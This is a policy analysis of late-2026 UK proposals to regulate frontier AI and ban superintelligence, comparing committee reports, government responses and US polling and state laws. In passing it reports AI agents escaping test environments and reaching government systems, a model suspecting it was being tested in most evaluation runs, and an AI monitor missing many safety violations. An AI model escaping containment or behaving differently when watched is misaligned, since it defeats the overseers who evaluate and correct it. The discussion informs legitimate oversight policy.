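The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped ControlAI draft the bill that Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. An MP can introduce a ten-minute-rule bill with only a title and supply the text later. However, the definition in Out-Law's news report on Sobel's bill, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs from the one in ControlAI's draft by only one word, so the draft is probably a good guide to the whole bill, though other clauses may have changed.

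ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can overpower, evade or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be an offence. A developer could commit the offence on purpose or through reckless disregard of the risk.

Much of the draft deals with what it calls precursors to superintelligence, which are easier to observe.

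- **Resources**, meaning computing power at first. The Home Secretary could require large data-centre companies to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, if known, what for. Any supplier of computing power would have to report suspected offences.
- **Skills**, meaning an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human control. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering relevant material out of the training data.
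- **Accelerants**, meaning automated AI research. The draft bans this outright unless a person approves the objectives and methods before each important stage. A laboratory could let AI agents run experiments that a researcher had approved, but it could not let them choose and run the next round overnight.

#### Penalties and powers

An individual who developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and further daily fines if it continued. The court would also have to confiscate the model and normally order its destruction. Automated AI research would carry the same maximum penalties as developing superintelligence. Ministers would set the fine for ignoring the required precautions, though the draft's penalty clause refers to the wrong subsection.

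Employees who took part in a company's offence could be personally liable unless they showed that they did not intend to, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Ministers would have to protect whistleblowers and create a scheme for reporting accidental breaches, which would give employees who discovered a problem some reason to report it.

The Home Secretary would enforce these rules. Inspectors could enter a company's offices and test any of its AI systems without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to stop a company's work if they reasonably believed that the work could contribute to superintelligence and that the company was breaking the law or was likely to. They could also issue an emergency direction to stop work at a company that had broken no rule, if a model's precursor skills were approaching a dangerous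 level. Each direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it.

The bill would therefore create binding rules without an independent regulator. The Home Secretary could ask another public authority to enforce the rules, but would keep the same powers and remain responsible for their use.

#### Effects on today's models

The bill would affect models far below superintelligence, because deliberately improving a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. For example, a London company might train a model to break into its clients' networks autonomously so that the clients can fix the weaknesses. On a literal reading, its engineers would be committing an offence with a maximum sentence of life, and their good intentions would not be a defence.

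A frontier developer whose model got better at hacking only as a side effect of getting better at programming would be in a stronger position. The court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, but the prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored that risk or took it unreasonably.

Supporters could reply that a ban has to apply early, because it would be useless once a superintelligent system existed. That is a good argument for restricting some dangerous skills, but it does not explain why the draft has no clear exemption for defensive security research. People who support a ban on superintelligence in a poll have not necessarily agreed to one without that exemption.

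#### The second reading

The bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November 2026, but the Commons probably did not debate it. Five days later, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that the Plaid Cymru MP would lead a forthcoming debate. If the headline is right, the Commons cannot have debated the bill on 13 November. A headline in a local newspaper is weak evidence, but such bills usually go undebated. They tend to come near the end of the Friday list, and once debating time has run out, a single MP can block one by calling out "object". Alternatively, Sobel may have postponed the second reading. Ministers had already declined to support the bill, as Stan reported in September, so it had little chance of going further.

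### The human rights committee's AI bill

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which proposed a much broader law on 14 September. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes a system in which AI products face stricter rules the more they threaten people's rights. Party-planning software would face few requirements, while a high-risk product, which might include a program that selects employees for dismissal, would need approval before anyone could sell or use it.

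Companies throughout the supply chain would have to look for risks and prevent unacceptable ones. In the dismissal example, the developer of the underlying model, the firm that turned it into a product and the employer would each have duties based on its role. The employer currently bears most of the responsibility.

UK parliamentarians have proposed a single independent body, set up by law, that would write codes of practice, monitor risks, take complaints and punish companies that break the rules. It could also remove systems from the market (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

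The committee's proposal would limit how capable an AI model could become, as well as what people could use it for. The committee's summary mentions bans only on the most dangerous uses, such as subliminal techniques. But Rijo quotes a passage of the full report that also proposes prohibiting the "development and provision" of very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. It gives artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human ability across most tasks) and superintelligence as examples.

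That is close to the aim of Sobel's bill, but others supported the idea too. Ten members attended the meeting on 9 September at which the committee agreed the report, and Lord Alton chaired the meeting. For enforcement, Sobel's bill relies on the Home Secretary, while the committee wants an independent regulator. Sobel publicly supports both.

The committee's plan is also much less precise. It would put broad principles in the law and leave the detail to codes of practice, which a regulator can update faster than Parliament can pass an act. The exact list of banned practices would follow a public consultation, so a developer could not tell from the report whether its next model would be legal.

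### The business committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a different approach in its November report. It listed ten things the UK lacks for dealing with frontier AI:

1. definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds
2. legal powers to obtain access to models
3. independent checks on companies' safety claims
4. sufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release
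5. evidence of safety before release
6. mandatory incident reports
7. powers to restrict or halt deployment
8. sufficient safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. adequate ways to hold companies liable and compensate victims
10. sufficient protection for whistleblowers

The first gap affects most of the others. Suppose tests show that a new model doubles an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus, from one in a million to two in a million. British law gives the company and the government no standard for judging whether that is acceptable, so even a regulator with strong powers would not know when to use them.

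A developer racing a competitor might give AISI three days to test a new model when the testers need three weeks, or refuse access altogether. With a legal power to demand access, officials could require the model by a fixed date and in a form they can test properly, for instance with the safety filters switched off.

Rules that apply when a product goes on sale would not cover internal deployment, where a company uses a model itself without selling it. A company might use thousands of copies of a powerful unreleased model to build the next one, and the rules would not apply even if those copies escaped and attacked someone else's systems. The committee notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Its chair, Byrne, told the Prime Minister on 30 November that the urgent debate of the past month was about companies using AI to improve AI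 without human involvement.

*Incident reports.* Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's network during a test and the developer shuts it down an hour later. The hospital may have to report a breach of patients' data, but the developer has no general duty to explain what its model did, so other hospitals might remain open to the same attack. If developers had to report such accidents, regulators would also see whether these were becoming more common.

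Officials and developers may also disagree after a release. Suppose that a week after a model goes on sale, a researcher finds a short prompt that makes it help with attacks on water companies. If the developer thinks a warning to users is enough, the model stays on sale unless officials have the power to stop it.

To fill the gaps, the committee recommends several kinds of law, including specific rules for known risks and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. The general duty would help with dangers Parliament had not foreseen, because a developer could not defend itself by pointing out that no rule mentioned the way its model had gone wrong.

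#### Who would enforce the rules?

The committee's summary does not name a regulator. It leaves the government to decide which risks are acceptable, with accountability to Parliament. The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that AISI depends on.

That concern is a reason to keep any regulator separate from AISI. A developer's engineers may show AISI a worrying test result because they want help understanding it. They would probably be more guarded if the same officials could fine the company or halt a model's release. Aviation has a similar division, in which the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines.

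Separation also has a drawback, because a new regulator would need expert testers, and AISI and the AI companies already compete for them. The regulator could rely on AISI's results instead, but companies might then treat AISI as part of the regulator anyway.

### The proposals side by side

The table uses ControlAI's draft for Sobel's bill and the 2023 text for Holmes's.

| Proposal | Scope | Regulator | Trigger | Power to halt |
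|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes's bill | Almost all AI | AI Authority, which co-ordinates existing regulators | A business develops, deploys or uses AI | None in the bill |
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | Home Secretary | Work on superintelligence, improvement in precursor skills, or automated AI research | Suspension notices and emergency directions |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | All AI, with stricter rules for higher risks | A single independent body | Level of risk to human rights | Prior approval for high-risk systems, and removal from the market |
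| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Mainly frontier AI | Not named in its summary | Risk thresholds that the government would have to define | Power to restrict or halt deployment |

Only the human rights committee's proposal clearly combines the two features most popular in the surveys, an independent regulator and the power to stop a harmful system. Apart from the business committee's proposal, it is also the furthest from becoming law.

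### Can a law define superintelligence?

Sobel has been involved in three different definitions of the AI to be covered in 2026. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, his March amendment covered AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three. The September bill drops the condition about international stability and concerns only the UK's security. The human rights committee's definition depends on the risk of widespread and very serious harm, which need not involve national security.

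The bill's definition could be too broad. It might cover a program that could disable police communications across the country, even if the program was useless at everything else. It is also unclear from the draft whether a system must be able to defeat all four branches of the state or only one.

Prosecutors could also find it too hard to prove that a system meets the definition. They would have to convince a jury that the system could overcome the authorities, which could be tested conclusively only by letting it try, and the developer's lawyers would answer that it had never done so.

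ControlAI's draft would regulate the precursors, which experts can measure. For example, testers can compare how many practice networks a new model and its predecessor each break into without help. The draft leaves experts to judge how large an improvement is "material", supported by tests and thresholds that ministers may set. Experts could disagree in good faith about the same results, which is a serious problem when the penalty may be life in prison.

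The draft lets ministers add new precursors as the technology changes, but adding to the list of dangerous skills would need the approval of both Houses. Under a fixed limit, such as an amount of computing power used in training, companies would know exactly whether the rules applied to them. But the limit would become less useful as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

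According to Out-Law, Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". His argument does not depend on an exact definition, and if he is right, an imprecise ban may be better than none. But a developer could not tell from such a ban which experiments to stop, and a criminal law has to make that clear.

### Developers based abroad

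ControlAI's draft applies only to activities in the UK. The offence covers work where a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place there. A company that trains a model in Texas under managers in San Francisco would commit no offence, however dangerous the model was. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could commit one even if the computers were in the United States. The law would therefore be hardest on DeepMind, the one leading developer with its main base in the UK. DeepMind could comply by stopping the work, but it might also be able to move the work to California.

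The sponsors accept that a national ban is not enough. ControlAI calls the ban a first step towards an international agreement, and the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year. The government would also have to prepare for the development of superintelligence abroad and rehearse its plans every six months. Sobel argues that delaying international talks makes AI more likely to become uncontrollable.

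This is a reasonable answer if other countries are willing to negotiate. A British ban would show that the government was serious, but it would give the United States and China little new reason to sign.

The committees' proposals reach further in one respect, because they include rules for products. A regulator could make safety evidence and incident reports a condition of selling a model in Britain, wherever the company was based. These conditions would not cover a model that a foreign company used only internally, so the internal deployment gap is probably the hardest for Britain to close alone. The business committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes the UK can secure in 2027.

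### Open-weight models

An order to halt deployment would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The business committee lists this problem among the ten gaps it identifies and notes that Chinese developers are increasingly producing such models, which are cheap and easy to adopt.

ControlAI's draft has no clause on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but some of its general rules would apply. A British company that downloaded a Chinese model and trained it further to improve its hacking would be developing a precursor skill in the UK. Operating a superintelligent model in Britain would be an offence wherever the model came from. If the model needed a large data centre, the centre's owner would have to report any suspicion about the customer, but the authorities might never find out about a model that could run on a few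 computers in an office. A court could order the destruction of every copy it could reach, but copies on foreign servers would survive.

The duties proposed by the human rights committee would apply to everyone in the supply chain, but a Chinese developer that gave its model away and had no British office could ignore them. The regulator would then have to pursue the British business using the model, the arrangement the committee criticised. Holmes's bill has the same weakness, since its requirements for AI officers and audits would be much easier to enforce against a British user than a foreign developer.

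ControlAI again proposes an international ban on developing dangerous models, to stop them before anyone can publish them. Until countries agree to one, British law could restrict what people in the UK do with a foreign open-weight model, but it could not prevent the model's release.

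## How has the UK government responded?

The government has spent money, reorganised itself and opened international talks, but by early December 2026 it had not placed any binding duties on frontier developers. Labour promised such duties in 2024, but ministers have since mostly said they will legislate "where necessary", which leaves the timing up to them.

### From the 2024 promise to the end of Starmer's government

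Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, also mentioned requirements for these developers, but no bill followed.

By January 2025 ministers were talking mainly about growth. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee about a "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth". But in another letter early that year, he warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore it. He promised to keep Parliament informed about AISI's work, but that work depended on the companies' cooperation.

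For the rest of 2025 ministers answered calls for a law by pointing to existing rules, as Lord Vallance did in June and Baroness Lloyd in November. Hersey reported that in early December the technology minister effectively dismissed an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future. Ministers could still have regulated a handful of companies through a much narrower bill, as Labour had promised, but they didn't propose one.

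When Lord Hunt called for an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, a minister replied that the best way to protect the UK was to make it a global leader in developing and deploying AI (*UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, Hersey, 2026). A few days later, another peer complained that leading AI companies kept breaking their safety pledges and asked when regulation would come. Lord Leong answered for the government that existing rules already applied and that ministers would legislate carefully where necessary (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

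In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, since AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that many of those images were already illegal and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to Westminster Brief. This did not really answer Dodds's question about compulsory checks before a model's release, because a law against the images only helps after someone has made them.

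Starmer's government planned to make testing before release compulsory, which would have partly kept the manifesto promise. The plans lapsed when his premiership ended in July 2026.

### Burnham's reorganisation

Burnham abolished DSIT, which had been responsible for AI policy. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over science, and the AI minister moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and co-ordinates other departments.

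The AI minister also became more senior. In February 2026 Narayan was an under-secretary, the lowest rank of minister (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). By October he was attending cabinet. In his speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan presented this as a sign of how seriously Britain takes AI.

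A minister with a seat at the cabinet table can get decisions faster, but the reorganisation gave him no new powers over companies.

### September and October 2026

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether, after a recent AI incident, the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering legal requirements. She was also concerned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, intended to keep chairing a public research funder while working as a lobbyist for Anthropic.

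Four days later Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, and Downing Street declined to back it. According to Breese, Narayan said at Labour's autumn conference that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because the UK had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

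This is a weak argument. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, they can sue, but prosecutors are unlikely to get involved. Copyright law also doesn't cover how dangerous a model is, so a company that had paid for all its training data could build a superintelligent system without infringing copyright.

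The shortage of data centres is a better argument, but the shortage could ease, and a laboratory in London can train models on computers abroad. UK copyright law would be little help if it did. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about how Stability AI had trained an image generator after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK.

Ministers have not ruled out a law. On 16 September Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, denying that he had sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and enclosing an article he had written for the Times. He said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which could mean anything from new guidance to a licensing regime.

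#### The statement of 12 October

In his statement to the Commons on 12 October, Narayan said the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. Most of the measures he announced were about making the government better prepared:

- The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 of them in 18 departments.
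- Officials were planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm.
- The government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help to verify companies' claims about their AI systems.
- An AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs and which reports to the Prime Minister, would lead the wider work.

None of these measures requires a developer to do anything. The only new legislation mentioned in the statement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Narayan said ministers were considering how the bill could help officials learn about near misses and investigate AI incidents, and ministers tabled their new clause that month.

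On the same day, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the technical practices that AISI thought frontier developers most urgently needed. It describes this work as a contribution to an industry-wide effort and says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements", but adds that the practices could later inform formal technical standards. If Parliament passed a frontier AI law, the law could refer to those standards, so AISI's work may still help prepare for binding rules.

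### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

De Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's two directors, told Burnham in a letter dated 29 November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. The final stage would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. As part of the evidence, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

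AI is also getting better at hacking. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

The directors also warned that no known method can ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Faisal reports that in 85% of runs in AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, the model suspected it was being tested. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave after release. Compulsory tests would have the same problem as voluntary ones, so a law giving AISI access to every model would not be enough on its own.

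Using AI to supervise AI may not solve the problem either. Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. The figure rose to 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that the directors stressed how uncertain they were, but warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". That is a serious problem for a government that plans to legislate only once the need is clear, because a bill usually takes months to pass.

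### The announcements of 30 November

Burnham quoted the letter when he appeared before the Liaison Committee the next day. AI had also just become a more immediate problem for the government, because a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records the four principles he proposed:

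1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents rapidly.
3. Independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. AI is a force for good, and developers keep their models out of the hands of bad actors.

Parliament could turn most of these principles into legal duties. For example, it could require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours and fine them if they did not. As long as openness is only a principle, each company decides how open to be. In his exchange with Burnham, Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company was using AI to keep AI safe. According to Byrne, Burnham said the principles had come partly from his talks with the companies and should start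 a conversation about "global guardrails".

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami (on 14 and 15 December, according to Faisal). G20 agreements are political commitments, not treaties, so a compact would not bind any company until governments passed their own laws.

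The Prime Minister's Office also said that the Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Only part of the money will go to testing, but it could help AISI recruit.

The table classifies the main measures since Burnham took office.

| Measure | Type | Binding duty on frontier developers? |
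|---|---|---|
| AI minister moves to the Cabinet Office and attends cabinet | Organisation | No |
| AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance | Organisation | No |
| Wider use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software | Spending | No |
| Plans for responding to incidents with AI agents | Organisation | No |
| New clause in the cyber bill, October | Law, if the bill passes | Possibly, for developers that essential services rely on |
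| Four principles | Diplomacy | No |
| Manchester Compact | Diplomacy | No |
| AISI's expertise offered to other countries | Diplomacy | No |
| AI cabinet committee, chaired by Burnham | Organisation | No |
| £500 million in the Budget | Spending | No |
| Review of all departments' cyber defences | Organisation | No |
| Planned amendment to the cyber bill, committing ministers to review whether it should cover government services | Law, if the bill passes | No |

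None of the measures Burnham announced on 30 November creates a binding duty on frontier developers. The October clause comes closest. On Smith's reading, it would be the first British law to give officials powers of inspection and testing over frontier developers. But it would be a poor way to control a model that a company kept in its own laboratory, where recursive self-improvement would probably begin.

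### Responses to the two committees

The government's response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November, two months after the committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator. It had not appeared by 17 November. The delay suggests that ministers had not agreed what to say, though it does not mean that they will reject the recommendations.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November, so the government has until about 18 January 2027 to respond. Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed many of those in the report. They cover some of the same subjects, such as independent checks and incident reports, but do not provide any of the legal powers the committee found to be missing.

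By 2 December ministers had still not announced a frontier AI bill. They were due to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

### Ministers' reasons for not legislating now

#### Existing regulators

Ministers say that existing regulators know their sectors best and can draw on AISI's research. Westminster Brief reproduces a ministerial answer in the Lords that makes this argument about superintelligence. Relying on sector regulators works well for a product such as a bank's lending software, but badly for an unreleased model. If an AI agent broke out of a developer's test environment and attacked a company abroad, no sector regulator would have an obvious reason to step in, because no British bank or hospital would be using the model. AISI could warn the regulators, but a warning would not give them the power to make the developer stop.

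#### Growth

Lord Leong said legislation should not stifle innovation, and the minister who answered Lord Hunt in January treated leadership in AI as a form of protection. Strict rules could delay the release of new models in Britain, which would hurt businesses that use them and security teams that need them to find weaknesses before attackers do.

But rules for about a dozen frontier developers would place no direct burden on a small company selling appointment software. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. This is plausible, though many people already use AI despite their concerns. Concern for growth is a good reason to keep the rules narrow and the tests quick, but not to reject rules altogether.

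Leading in AI also may not protect Britain. British hospitals could adopt AI faster than any others and still depend on a model from California that nobody in Britain can inspect without permission.

#### The pace of change

AI is changing so fast that a law could soon be outdated. A rule written for chatbots, for example, might not cover AI agents. Lord Leong's promise to legislate "carefully" suggests that ministers are worried about this.

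The best reply is that Parliament can set general duties in law and let a regulator update the details, as the human rights committee proposed. The pace of change also makes waiting more dangerous. If AI changed more slowly, ministers could watch for problems and then pass a law, but AISI's directors warned that the clearest evidence may arrive too late for that.

#### Building expertise first

In his October speech, Narayan argued that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and compared AI to the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children who worked in the factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which began with just four inspectors.

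He is right that a regulator without experts would be useless, but the example of the inspectorate supports his critics at least as much. An Act of Parliament created the inspectorate and gave its inspectors the right to enter factories. AISI has more than 100 specialists but no right of entry.

#### Relations with Washington

The United States affects British policy mainly by controlling things Britain needs. Most frontier developers are American, and Narayan told the Commons that officials had worked with the US government as well as the companies to keep AISI's access to new models. If Washington saw a British law as an attack on American companies, AISI could lose that access, and British hospitals and banks might have to wait longer for the latest models.

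A supporter of binding rules would answer that access that depends on goodwill may disappear just when AISI most needs it, such as after its testers find something embarrassing. The political risk may also be smaller than it was. Burnham took the word "guardrails" from President Trump, which suggests that some rules would not offend Washington, though using the same word does not mean they want the same policy. The objection is still probably the hardest to answer, because the UK can pass a law to punish companies for withholding models but cannot make the US government cooperate.

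#### The need for international agreement

Narayan also argues that no country can solve these problems alone, because increasingly capable open-weight models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". In the January Lords debate, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces, a minister said international collaboration was essential because many countries are developing AI and its effects cross borders.

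This is true, but Britain could also act at home. It could require incident reports from any company that sells a model there while asking other countries to do the same, and it would probably be more persuasive if it already had such a rule. The advantage of waiting is that companies would face one set of international rules instead of a British set that might soon need changing.

Burnham wants an agreement by the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, but he admitted that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the cyber tasks AI can complete keep doubling in length every five months, they will be about five times as long by then (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3).

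## What has happened in the United States and the European Union?

Americans and Germans support AI regulation almost as strongly as the British do, but their laws differ. The EU has put binding duties on developers of the most powerful models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The United States has no such federal law, although California and New York have passed laws of their own.

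### A survey in seven countries

The best international comparison comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, July 2026). In December 2025 the polling company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults online, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Respondents first said how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

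They then took part in a conjoint experiment, comparing nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. A computer randomly picked each proposal's aim (people's safety or technological innovation), who would write it (government authorities or technology firms), and its level (national or international). A respondent might have to choose between international safety rules written by governments and national rules for innovation written by technology firms. From thousands of such choices, the researchers could work out how much each feature raised or lowered a proposal's chances of being chosen.

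| Country | Support for regulation (1 to 7) | Preferred aim | Preferred author | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
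| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

The gap between Britain and Germany is only a quarter of a point, and people in different countries use rating scales differently, so the exact order means little.

Across the seven countries, a safety aim raised a proposal's chances of being chosen by 12 percentage points, while government authorship and international rules each added about three. The two proposals in a pair had the same aim 43% of the time, so when their aims differed, about 61% of people must have chosen the one aimed at safety (50 + 12 ÷ 0.57 ÷ 2). The same calculation gives only about 53% for government authorship.

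That is far closer than the UK AI Compass result, in which 78% of Britons preferred government powers to trusting companies. The alternative in the Compass was no rules, whereas here the technology firms would at least write some. The preference for government also grew by three to four points after the first set of questions, which implies that it was close to zero at the start. The survey is therefore good evidence that people put safety first, but weak evidence about who they want to write the rules.

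Lundgren and Tallberg's findings provide no evidence about support for an independent regulator, because they did not include one as an option. Respondents who distrusted both ministers and companies still had to choose between them.

The data also have quality problems. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger. Only 3% of the British sample had a low level of education, and weighting made some of these people count for 16 others. The unweighted results point the same way.

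People who saw AI as risky were more likely to support regulation. Left-right ideology and trust in government made no difference. In the American survey by Bullock and colleagues, however, people who trusted the government were more supportive.

### What Americans want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly, while 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The figures come from a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC.

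Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported a figure of 63% in February, about the same as in the AP-NORC poll. However, 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose a speed. Among Pew's respondents with a view, the figure was 75% (63 ÷ 84). The two polls therefore give no sign that concern about the pace rose over the summer.

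Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents in October wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more, but this finding needs support from other sources because Navigator advises progressive campaigners. The Annenberg Public Policy Center provides some support, finding that 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

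In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

Americans agree much less about who should regulate AI. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Independent experts were probably not an option, since those answers account for 89% of voters and Navigator Research found that experts outside both government and industry were the most trusted to regulate AI. As in Britain, the results depend largely on which options a poll offers.

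Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapprove of how President Trump is handling AI. A politician in either party could gain from this, but voters rank AI below inflation and the economy as a priority.

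### The Senate vote and the state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the removal after abandoning a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate.

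The vote showed that opponents in both parties could defeat a measure that much of the industry and the White House wanted. It isn't evidence that all 99 senators who voted for removal wanted states to regulate AI, since Cruz himself joined them once it was clear that he would lose.

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per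 violation.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That office is the closest America has to a dedicated frontier AI regulator, but it is part of a department whose head the governor appoints.

Neither law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. They mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing and keep their own promises. Even so, they give officials in California and New York a legal right to be told about an accident, which UK ministers do not have.

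A Democrat wrote California's law, and Democrats control the state's legislature. New York's bill also had Democratic sponsors but won votes from both parties. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up work on a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

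### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. After the Senate's vote, Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other officials to use federal funding to pressure states. The order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested each such move since, and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

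In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

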